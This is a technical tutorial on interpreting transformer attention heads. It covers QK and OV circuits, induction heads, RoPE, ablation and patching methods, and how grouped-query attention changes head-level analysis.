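# Interpreting attention heads under grouped-query, latent, sliding-window and linear attention

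## What is an attention head, and what do head-level methods measure?

A transformer language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of alternating attention and MLP layers. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, small feed-forward networks) process each token separately. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each contains several attention heads working in parallel. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes, have spent much of their effort on single heads because heads are the only route between positions and because each head produces a table of weights showing how much it draws on each earlier token.

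Head-level methods were developed when every head had its own queries, keys and values. Most recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, use other designs to save memory. We need to write out the classic head in full to see how this change affects the methods.

### One head in full

The vector at each position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its own result back, so the stream at any depth is the token's embedding plus everything earlier layers wrote. Let $x_i$ be the stream at position $i$, with $d_{\text{model}}$ entries, hundreds in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. A head works in a much smaller space of $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions, often 64 or 128. In the notation of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the head first computes a query, a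 key and a value at every position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i,\qquad k_j = W_K x_j,\qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

It then scores each earlier position $j$ against the current position $i$ and turns the scores into weights with a softmax:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},\qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l\le i} e^{s_{il}}}\quad (j\le i)$$

The weights in each row of $A$, the attention pattern, are positive and sum to one. Finally the head averages the values with those weights and projects the average back up to the width of the stream:

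$$r_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\, v_j,\qquad h(x)_i = W_O\, r_i$$

In multi-head attention (MHA), the code stacks the vectors $r_i$ of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. This is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block of columns per head, multiplying each $r_i$ by its head's block $W_O$, and summing the results. Each head therefore adds its own $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream, which is why we can speak of "the output of a head".

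Real models also apply layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each read. Elhage and colleagues fold the fixed part of that step into the neighbouring weights and treat the rest as a scale factor that varies from token to token.

### The QK and OV circuits

Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score removes both of them, and the same goes for the value:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},\quad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K \qquad\qquad h(x)_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j,\quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

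The head's QK circuit, $W_{QK}$, determines where it attends, and its OV circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what it writes when it attends there. Both are square matrices on the full residual stream, but each factors through the head dimension, so its rank is at most $d_{\text{head}}$. With a 768-dimensional residual stream and 64-dimensional heads, each circuit is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64.

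The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is more meaningful than $W_Q$ or $W_K$ alone. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_Q$ with $M W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(M^\top)^{-1} W_K$ changes the queries and keys but leaves every attention score the same. A single coordinate of a key therefore has no meaning on its own.

The two halves of a head can be studied separately using a method that Elhage and colleagues call freezing attention patterns. The model is run once to record $A$ for every head, then run again with those patterns held fixed. Each head is then a linear function of the residual stream, and in a model without MLP layers the output is, up to normalisation, a linear function of the input tokens.

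Multiplying a head's $W_{OV}$ by the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final residual stream into logits (the raw scores from which the model computes next-token probabilities), gives a token-to-token circuit. Each entry of $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ is the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of a given token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so people use summaries. Copying is usually measured by the sign of the eigenvalues, since a positive eigenvalue marks a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mostly copying by this test. Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but not proof, because a head whose matrix has only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some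 of the tokens it attends to.

The factored form also predicts errors. If a head attends to "keep" and makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" more likely. This is because the QK circuit determines how strongly the current word ("in" or "at") attends to "keep", while the OV circuit determines which next words "keep" makes more likely, regardless of the current word. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights.

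### Composition, and the induction circuit

A head in a later layer can read what an earlier head wrote through its queries, keys or values. In Q-composition, it reads through its queries, so the earlier head's output at the current token influences where the later head attends. In K-composition, it reads through its keys, so the earlier head's output at an earlier token changes how strongly that token matches a query. In V-composition, it reads through its values, which leaves its attention pattern unchanged but lets it move information that the earlier head already moved. Two heads joined by V-composition behave like one "virtual" head with pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV circuit $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$.

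The weights alone give a rough measure of how strongly two heads compose. For K-composition it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Q-composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and V-composition puts $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ in its place. One normally subtracts the value that random matrices of the same shape would give. The measure is easy to get wrong. A bug in the authors' own linear-algebra library made their two-layer model look as if it had a single source of composition. The corrected figure shows two later heads also reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

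The induction circuit is the clearest example of what composition makes possible. After the five tokens *copper kettle beside the copper*, a sensible guess for the sixth is *kettle*.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 2 attends to position 1 and writes a copy of "copper" into the stream there. Position 2 now holds "kettle" and, in a separate subspace, "the token before me was copper".
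2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 forms a query from "copper". Its keys read the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so the best match is position 2. Position 1, which holds "copper" itself, does not match, because its key describes its predecessor.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token at position 2, and the logit of "kettle" rises.

The important term is $x_5^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_1$, which is K-composition. A single head could not produce it, because the score between two positions depends only on the residual stream at those positions, and the stream at "kettle" contains no information about the preceding token until another head writes it there.

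*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a second way to build the circuit. An early head at the second "copper" finds the first one and copies its *position*, and the induction head uses that position, shifted forward by one, as its query. This is Q-composition, and it works only if the stream contains position information. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported signs of it in GPT-2. Models that use rotary embeddings, described below, keep position out of the stream, so we should expect them to use K-composition instead.

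In two-layer models, the textbook induction circuit describes the previous-token head almost completely and the induction head fairly well. In a replication printed with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the models' attention scores with idealised ones. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the increase in loss from ablating that head. For the induction head, a rule that attends to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%.

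### The induction score and the logit difference

In large models nobody reads induction heads off the weights. Olsson and colleagues define them by behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The usual induction score measures only the attention half. For a random sequence of length $L$ shown twice, it is the average weight on the "right" token:

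$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} A_{i,\;i-L+1}$$

A score of 1 means the head puts all its attention there. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) used a close variant. It repeated 50 random tokens four times, excluding the most common and rarest 4% of the vocabulary, and averaged the result over five sequences. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and a few reached 0.98.

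An induction score that leaves out copying shows where a head attends on random text, but not whether it copies the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that helps with translation and scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. In their models above 16 layers, they also found a small number of heads with good prefix matching and *negative* copying scores, meaning that these heads lower the logit of the token they attend to. The score also misses related heads that Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy whole words or concepts. When they ablated the token-level induction heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

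The induction score describes an attention pattern. To measure a head's effect on the answer, most studies use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, such as $\text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome})$. It equals the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends it over other metrics partly because it can detect components that push against the right answer. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit difference can also be split by head. Up to the final rescaling, each head's direct contribution is its output vector projected onto the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. This contribution can be split further by source token, since the head's output is a weighted sum of values.

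### RoPE turns one QK matrix into many

The head written out above has no sense of distance, and real models have to supply one. Most now use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which groups the dimensions of each query and key into pairs and rotates pair $t$ at position $m$ by the angle $m\theta_t$. Some pairs turn fast and others slowly. If $R_m$ is the matrix that does all these rotations at once, then $R_i^\top R_j = R_{j-i}$, and the score becomes, as *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) lays out for queries and keys,

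$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The absolute positions cancel, leaving only their difference. The matrix in the middle changes with that difference, so the head has a family of QK circuits, $W_{QK}(\delta) = W_Q^\top R_\delta W_K$, with one member for each distance $\delta = j-i$, all built from the same $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Computing a composition score that involves $W_{QK}$ therefore requires specifying a distance. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) derives the same family for Gemma-2 and describes how to keep the matrix fixed by first applying a position-dependent operator to the two stream vectors. The inputs to the matrix are then no longer the plain residual stream.

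The tempting shortcut is to use $W_Q^\top W_K$ anyway, which is the member of the family for distance zero. For one pair of dimensions, the contribution to the score (before the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$) is

$$(q_1k_1+q_2k_2)\cos(\delta\theta_t) + (q_2k_1-q_1k_2)\sin(\delta\theta_t)$$

Only the sine term lets the head distinguish "one token back" from "one token ahead", and it vanishes at $\delta = 0$. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) measured how much of each head's rotary interaction lies in this term. The share correlates with previous-token behaviour at 0.53 and 0.42 in two Pythia models (a family built for research) and at 0.50 in a Llama model. The shortcut is therefore likely to mislead most on previous-token heads, which induction depends on.

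Under standard RoPE, the OV circuit uses the same matrix $W_{OV}$ at every distance, as *RoVE* (2026) notes before proposing to change this.

### What ablation and patching establish

An attention pattern shows where a head read from, but not whether anything depended on what it read. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the experiments that showed this. In some, researchers changed attention weights drastically and the predictions stayed the same. In others, heads with high average attention were dispensable, while heads with lower average attention were not. Researchers can test for this dependence by intervening on the head and seeing what changes.

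| Intervention | What goes in place of the head's output | What a changed answer indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | The output matters, its constant part included |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a reference set of texts | Its variation around that average matters |
| Resample ablation, or noising | Its value on a different prompt | The difference between the two prompts passes through the head |
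| Denoising | Its value on the clean prompt, put into a run on a corrupted prompt | The head's value is enough to bring the behaviour back |
| Path patching | Its value on another prompt, visible to one later component only | The two components have a direct connection |

The first two rows differ in how much of a head's output they remove. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes that output as a mean $\mu$ plus a deviation $\delta(x)$ that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Later layers were trained with $\mu$ present, so zero is an arbitrary value for them, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and part of the damage from zero ablation may come from the missing constant. How much this matters depends on the case. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the five most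 important heads for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference well within the variation between runs. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6 points. *Thinking Sparks!*, on the other hand, kept zero ablation because the mean versions it tried often failed to separate one group of heads from another.

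Activation patching copies activations between two runs of the model, and it is more precise because the experimenter picks what differs between them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Patching between these finds the parts of the model that handle the landmark, but not the parts that handle English grammar, which both prompts share. The direction of the copy also matters. Noising copies corrupt activations into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary, and denoising copies clean activations into the corrupt run to test whether it is sufficient. If a behaviour needs both head A and head B, noising finds each of them, but denoising either one alone does nothing. If either head is enough, denoising finds each of them, but noising either one alone does nothing.

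When researchers ablate an important head, "backup" heads in later layers often take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these heads restore about 70% of what was lost. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the ablated head was doing nothing. Olsson and colleagues also caution, about their own ablations, that the contributions of heads in models with MLP layers do not simply add up, so removing heads one at a time may not capture their full effect.

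Crosbie and Shutova provide an example of a careful head ablation. They replaced the top 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads by induction score, about ten heads, with their mean activations. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers. On a task of spotting repeated letters with ten examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 59.7% when they ablated the induction heads, and to 85.9% when they ablated the random heads. Ablating the top 3% by induction score lowered it to 51.5%, about chance. They then left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Doing this to the top 3% gave an accuracy of 58.7%, so most of the damage came from losing that attention pattern. This knockout also changes the heads' attention to other tokens, because the softmax redistributes the blocked weight among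 them.

A simple coding mistake can invalidate these measurements. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examined a natural but wrong way to zero out head $h$, which is to zero that head's share of the channels in the attention layer's output. The output matrix has already mixed the heads by then, so this removes a small part of every head's contribution. The resulting effects were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation, made before the output matrix (r = 0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The correct ablation identified five heads whose effect held up on new data and clearly exceeded that of matched controls, but the evidence that these heads were specific to the tested task was not robust.

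### The KV cache, and why designers changed the head

The newer designs were introduced to save memory, not to make models harder or easier to interpret. A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token's query attends to the keys and values of every earlier token. Recomputing these at each step would be wasteful, so the software stores them in the KV cache. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) gives the cache's size for one MHA layer and $N$ tokens as $2\,N\,N_{\text{heads}}\,d_{\text{head}}$ numbers.

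Under MHA, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, 128 dimensions per head and two bytes per number would store half a megabyte of keys and values per token. A context of 131,000 tokens would then need about 69 GB for a single user, roughly four times the memory needed for the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model of that shape. Queries don't add to this storage because the model uses each one once and discards it. Designers have therefore mostly kept the number of query heads unchanged and reduced the storage needed for keys and values.

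Head-level methods rest on four properties of the classic design, and each economy gives up at least one of them.

- Every head has separate weights. Its QK and OV circuits are its own, and removing it takes its keys and values along and nobody else's.
- There is an explicit attention pattern, and it sums to one. The induction score needs this, as does any comparison of "how much" two heads attend to something.
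- Every past token is within reach. Only then does a low induction score mean that a head does not look for the repeated token, when the alternative is that it cannot see it.
- For a fixed pattern, the output is linear in the values. The OV circuit, the freezing trick and the splitting of a logit by source token all depend on it.

The main departures, each with a model that uses it, are these:

| Design | Change from the classic head | Open-weight model |
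|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention (GQA) | Several query heads share one set of keys and values | Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) |
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA) | All heads compute keys and values from one short compressed vector per token | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) |
| Sliding-window attention | In most layers, heads see only a recent stretch of text | Gemma 3 (Google, 2025) |
| Linear attention | A fixed-size memory replaces the softmax and the growing cache | Qwen3-Next (Alibaba, 2025), which keeps softmax attention in a quarter of its layers |

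Serret and colleagues describe GQA as nearly ubiquitous in modern open models. Llama-3-8B uses it, so Crosbie and Shutova, who studied that model, were already applying a classic method to heads that share keys and values. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, distinguishes whether a design still computes an exact softmax from whether each head still has its own key and value projections. Linear attention does not compute a softmax. GQA does, but its heads share key and value projections within groups, which suggests that its attention patterns remain readable while claims about one head's weights need more care.

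The companies behind the leading closed models mostly do not publish their attention designs, so nearly all the evidence on how these changes affect interpretation comes from open-weight models. How far that evidence applies to the closed models is largely guesswork.

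## Do the QK and OV circuits survive when query heads share keys and values?

The QK and OV circuits survive exactly under grouped-query attention (GQA), where several query heads share one KV head. Each query head still has its own QK circuit and its own OV circuit, but each circuit is a product of two matrices, and one of them is now shared across the KV group (a KV head and all the query heads that read it). This sharing limits how much the heads in a group can differ and changes which comparisons between heads make sense.

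### The grouped head written out

Let $g(h)$ be the KV head that query head $h$ reads. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a function of this kind to cover all the designs with one formula. If every query head has a KV head to itself, the layer is ordinary MHA. If all query heads read the same KV head, it is multi-query attention. GQA is anything in between. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 KV heads, so each KV head serves four neighbouring query heads. In the notation used so far,

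$$q_i^{h} = W_Q^{h} x_i,\qquad k_j^{g} = W_K^{g} x_j,\qquad v_j^{g} = W_V^{g} x_j$$

$$A_{ij}^{h} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^{h}\cdot k_j^{g(h)}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),\qquad \text{out}_i^{h} = W_O^{h}\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}^{h}\, v_j^{g(h)}$$

Substituting as before gives the two circuits of query head $h$ (RoPE comes in further down):

$$W_{QK}^{h} = (W_Q^{h})^\top\, W_K^{g(h)},\qquad W_{OV}^{h} = W_O^{h}\, W_V^{g(h)}$$

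Each head $h$ has its own query and output matrices but shares its key and value matrices with the other heads in its group. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) divides the weights the same way in its study of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models.

The QK and OV decomposition needs no approximation when query heads share keys and values. Each circuit still has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$, each attention pattern still sums to one, and the layer's output is still an exact sum of one contribution per query head, as *PeekKV* (2026) points out. Researchers can therefore freeze attention patterns, test for copying with eigenvalues and split a logit difference by head and source token, as they do in MHA. Independently of sharing, Qwen3 rescales each query and key to a standard length before the dot product, so the QK matrix gives the score only up to a factor that varies from token to token.

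Code written for MHA needs 32 key matrices in such a layer, and the easy fix is to copy each KV head's matrices four times. This gives the correct attention scores, but any statistic that treats the copies as separate matrices counts each KV head's weights four times.

### What heads in a group can do differently

All the query heads in a group use the same keys, so if $W_K^g$ discards a feature of an earlier token, none of them can use that feature to select which tokens to attend to. $W_V^g$ also limits them to reading the same subspace of the residual stream, which has at most 128 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, so they can't move information that lies outside it. Each head still has its own queries, and therefore its own attention pattern, and its own output matrix, which determines where in the stream it writes.

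*Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) arranges the keys of all heads at one token as a table with one row per head. It treats MHA and GQA as special cases of one way of factoring this table. In Llama-3.1-8B the table has 32 rows, but only 8 are distinct.

The algebra also shows what a whole group does with one source token. Summing over its query heads, the group moves the following from position $j$ to position $i$:

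$$\Big(\sum_{h\,:\,g(h)=g} A_{ij}^{h}\, W_O^{h}\Big)\, W_V^{g}\, x_j$$

For each source token, the attention weights of the heads in a group determine a weighted sum of their output matrices, which acts on a single shared value vector. If two heads in the group have the same attention pattern, they compute the same average and behave as one head with output matrix $W_O^{1}+W_O^{2}$. Two MHA heads with the same pattern could still carry different information because they have separate value matrices.

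A small example shows how much freedom is left. Take a stream with three directions, standing for "person", "place" and "current word", and three tokens: "Anna" at $(1,0,0)$, "Oslo" at $(0,1,0)$ and the current token at $(0,0,1)$. One KV head with two dimensions serves both query heads:

$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\0&4&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

At the current token, query head 1 produces the query $(1,0)$ and query head 2 produces $(0,1)$. Head 1's output matrix writes the two value coordinates back to the person and place directions, and head 2's output matrix does the same with a minus sign. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the results are:

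| | Query head 1 | Query head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for Anna, Oslo, current token | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 0 |
| Attention weights | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | 0.018, 0.965, 0.018 |
| Average value | (0.965, 0.018) | (0.018, 0.965) |
| Output to the stream | (0.965, 0.018, 0) | (−0.018, −0.965, 0) |

Head 1 finds the person and copies it, while head 2 finds the place and suppresses it. The OV circuit has eigenvalues 1, 1 and 0 for head 1 and −1, −1 and 0 for head 2, so the eigenvalue test correctly marks head 1 as copying and head 2 as the opposite, even though they share every key and value. If the stream had a fourth direction that marked plural nouns, and $W_V$ ignored it, neither head could pass that information on, whatever its output matrix. In MHA, head 2 could have had its own value matrix that read that direction.

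Changing a shared key or value matrix affects every query head in the group. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) account for this in *BELT*, a method that compresses the KV cache by replacing key and value matrices with lower-rank ones. For a shared key matrix, they add up the disturbance to the attention patterns of all the query heads in the group. For a shared value matrix, the error in the group's output includes a term for each pair of query heads, because two heads' errors can reinforce or cancel each other when the layer sums their outputs. An interpretability researcher who edits $W_V^g$ to change one head also changes the other heads in the group.

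### How much of the stream a layer can read

Llama-3.1-8B has a residual stream of width 4096. Each layer has 8 KV heads of 128 dimensions, so its stacked key matrices have 1024 rows. The layer's keys can therefore depend on at most 1024 directions of the stream, which leaves at least 3072 that have no effect on the keys.

| Per layer | MHA with 32 heads | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions the queries can read | up to 4096 | up to 4096 |
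| Directions the keys can read | up to 4096 | up to 1024 |
| Directions the values can read | up to 4096 | up to 1024 |
| Directions the heads can write to | up to 4096 | up to 4096 |
| Weights in the key and value matrices | 33.6 million | 8.4 million |

These are upper limits, and a trained MHA layer may use far fewer than 4096 directions. If one layer's keys miss a direction, the queries, the MLP layers and the keys of other layers may still read it. The limit is lower in Qwen2.5-7B, which has width 3584 and only 4 KV heads per layer, so the keys in each layer can read at most 512 directions, a seventh of the stream.

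The same arithmetic affects composition. The K-composition score of the previous section is built on the product $W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$, which under GQA becomes

$$(W_Q^{h_2})^\top\,\big[\,W_K^{g(h_2)}\, W_O^{h_1}\,\big]\, W_V^{g(h_1)}$$

The bracket describes how the earlier head's output affects the later layer's keys, and it is the same for all the query heads in the later group. If it is zero, all of them have a K-composition score of zero with that earlier head; otherwise, their scores differ only through their queries. Between two layers of Llama-3.1-8B there are 1024 K-composition scores, one for each pair of query heads, but only 256 different brackets. V-composition has the same structure, with $W_V^{g(h_2)} W_O^{h_1}$ in the bracket. Only Q-composition has a separate bracket for every query head, because the heads do not share queries.

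Four high K-composition scores in one group are not four independent findings, because the heads share a key matrix. The usual correction for random matrices still works for a single pair of heads. But a test of whether a whole group stands out needs a random model that also has one key matrix per group. Otherwise, the clustering will look more surprising than it is.

Induction depends on K-composition, so when a previous-token head feeds one induction head, the other query heads in the group have the same "token before me" information in their keys. Their queries determine whether they use it. This also holds under RoPE, which applies its rotation between the query matrix and the product of the shared key matrix and the previous-token head's OV matrix. That product is the same at every distance, and the rotation changes only how it combines with each query.

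### A common basis within each group

In MHA, the basis of each head's queries and keys is arbitrary. In GQA, the keys belong to several heads, so a change of basis by an invertible matrix $M$ has to be the same for all of their queries:

$$W_K^{g} \to (M^\top)^{-1} W_K^{g},\qquad W_Q^{h} \to M\,W_Q^{h}\quad\text{for every } h \text{ with } g(h)=g$$

The example with Anna and Oslo shows why. Suppose we swap the two key coordinates, so that Anna's key becomes $(0,4)$ and Oslo's $(4,0)$. Head 1 keeps its behaviour if we change its query to $(0,1)$. But if we leave head 2's query at $(0,1)$, head 2 now attends to Anna, so both queries have to change together.

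Several papers on training and compression derive versions of this rule. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) treats the simplest case, in which $M$ only multiplies the queries by a constant, and finds one free constant per group. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves that sharing keys leaves one free rotation per group instead of one per query head. For values, *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows that any invertible change of the shared value basis leaves every OV product unchanged if each query head's output matrix undoes it. This is exact in algebra, but rounding the new weights to the model's storage format can produce small differences.

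Sharing keys and values helps interpretation because the query matrices within a GQA group all use the same coordinates, so we can compare them directly. Such a comparison is meaningless in MHA, where each head's query matrix could be in a different basis. If two heads in a GQA group have equal query matrices, or one is twice the other, that relationship is a property of the model and not of the basis used to write its weights. The same is true of their output matrices, which share the same value coordinates.

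Angles between queries need more care, because a change of basis that stretches some coordinates also changes the angles. The correlation between the two heads' attention scores over the same keys is a safer measure, because no permitted change of basis affects it. Heads in different groups, as in MHA, can be compared only through products such as $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$.

RoPE removes most of the remaining freedom. A change of basis now has to leave $W_Q^\top R_\delta W_K$ the same at every distance $\delta$, so $M$ must commute with all the rotations $R_\delta$. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, derives that this leaves one rotation and one rescaling for each pair of coordinates. The swap in the example would no longer be allowed if its two coordinates formed a RoPE pair, because it would reverse the direction of rotation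 and make one token back look like one token ahead. A quarter turn would still be allowed. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for bases that make weights easier to store at low precision, considers only rotations and does not change the query-key basis, because RoPE permits too few rotations there to help.

Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts $HD^2$ free parameters on the query-key side of plain MHA with $H$ heads of dimension $D$, and $GD$ for GQA with RoPE and $G$ groups. For a layer of Llama-3.1-8B's shape, these counts are 524,288 and 1,024, respectively. The value side keeps its full freedom within each group because RoPE is not applied to the values.

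Pairs of key coordinates therefore regain some meaning, although a single coordinate is still arbitrary because its pair can rotate. Each pair has a fixed frequency and contributes the same amount to the attention score in every permitted basis. We can therefore measure how much of a head's score comes from fast-turning pairs and how much from slow ones, and compare heads this way.

### What merging separate heads costs

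The arbitrary basis of each MHA head matters when converting an MHA model to GQA. In *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2024) did this with LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 heads per layer, each with its own keys and values. They first ran the model on 262,144 tokens of web text, compared the keys and values of different heads in the same layer, and found that most pairs were almost orthogonal.

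Two heads can store the same information in different bases and still look orthogonal, so low similarity does not by itself show that they store different things. Jin and colleagues rotated the heads to match each other as closely as possible, which does not change the model's output. They could use any orthogonal matrix for the values, but only rotations within RoPE pairs for the keys. The similarities rose substantially.

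To merge the heads, they gave each group a new pair of key and value matrices, starting from the average of the old ones, and phased out the old ones during further training. The merged model learned to match the outputs of the original, which they had first fine-tuned on the same tasks. These are the average accuracies on eight question-answering datasets:

| KV heads per layer | Merged without alignment | Best of six aligned versions |
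|---|---|---|
| 32 (the original model) | 85.48 | 85.48 |
| 16 | 84.60 | 86.35 |
| 8 | 81.65 | 84.54 |
| 4 | 77.03 | 82.36 |

With 8 KV heads, as in Llama-3.1-8B, merging lowers the score by 3.8 points without alignment and 0.9 with it. This gap widens as more heads share keys and values. The aligned model with 16 KV heads scores higher than the original, but this is weak evidence that sharing helps, because Jin and colleagues trained it on 93 million tokens and the original on only 37 million. In the smaller Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, merging to 8 KV heads lowered the average more, from 71.37 to 64.99 without alignment and to 68.54 with the best alignment.

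How the heads were grouped mattered less than whether they were aligned. The best result with 8 KV heads came from grouping neighbouring heads without searching for similar ones. One aligned version, which grouped heads by the cosine similarity of their values, scored 80.32, worse than merging without alignment. Jin and colleagues suggest that errors from the transformation may accumulate in such cases.

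For interpretation, this means that raw similarity between the keys of two MHA heads is a poor indicator of whether the heads do similar things. The experiment measured only task accuracy after retraining, so it does not show whether heads keep their roles through the merge. A head that did induction in the original model might do something else afterwards, and checking this would require measuring each query head's induction score again.

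Models trained with GQA from the start have no separate keys to merge, but they may benefit differently from extra query heads and extra KV heads. In *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters with 21 combinations of query heads and KV heads. Each head of either kind adds two matrices with the same total number of parameters, but adding query heads lowered the loss (prediction error) more than adding the same number of KV heads. Both had diminishing returns.

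Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that query heads let a model capture more kinds of dependency, while KV heads let it store more about each token, and that capturing more kinds of dependency helps more. This fits the algebra, since a new query head adds a new attention pattern, whereas a new KV head only lets existing query heads stop sharing keys and values. The explanation also gives some support for treating each query head as a unit with its own function, although the study did not examine what any head does.

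The result may also lead designers to use larger groups. Chen and colleagues found that, at a context of 128,000 tokens, a 1.8-billion-parameter model with 8 query heads sharing one KV head could match the loss of a 1.2-billion-parameter model with 32 query heads and 8 KV heads, while using 51% less memory and 58% less computation. Their heads have 64 dimensions, so the keys in each layer of the larger model could read only 64 directions of a residual stream about 2048 wide.

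### Labelling heads from their weights

Since $W_{QK}^h$ is exact and does not depend on the choice of basis, it should be possible to learn something about a head without running the model. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, use it to separate retrieval heads, which look for relevant content far back in the text, from streaming heads, which mostly attend to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Their measure is the effective rank of $W_{QK}^h$. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are its singular values, which give the strength of each independent way in which a query can match a key, then

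$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l},\qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four holds 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Yang and colleagues label heads with low effective rank as retrieval heads, reasoning that a few strong matching directions suit a search for specific content. In Qwen2.5-7B, heads with lower effective rank tended to attend further back.

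The nonzero singular values of the full 4096 × 4096 matrix are the square roots of the eigenvalues of a 128 × 128 matrix, $\big(W_Q^{h} W_Q^{h\top}\big)\big(W_K^{g} W_K^{g\top}\big)$, so the full matrix need not be built. All query heads in a group share the second factor, so their effective ranks differ only because of their query matrices.

The method computes an effective rank for each query head, but Yang and colleagues need one label per group. They want to save memory by deleting old keys and values for streaming heads, and as *PeekKV* notes for its own method, deleting a shared entry frees memory only when it is dropped for every query head in the group. They average the effective ranks in each group and, in each layer, keep the full cache for the half of the groups with the lowest averages. For the other groups, they keep only the entries for the first 128 tokens and the latest 256.

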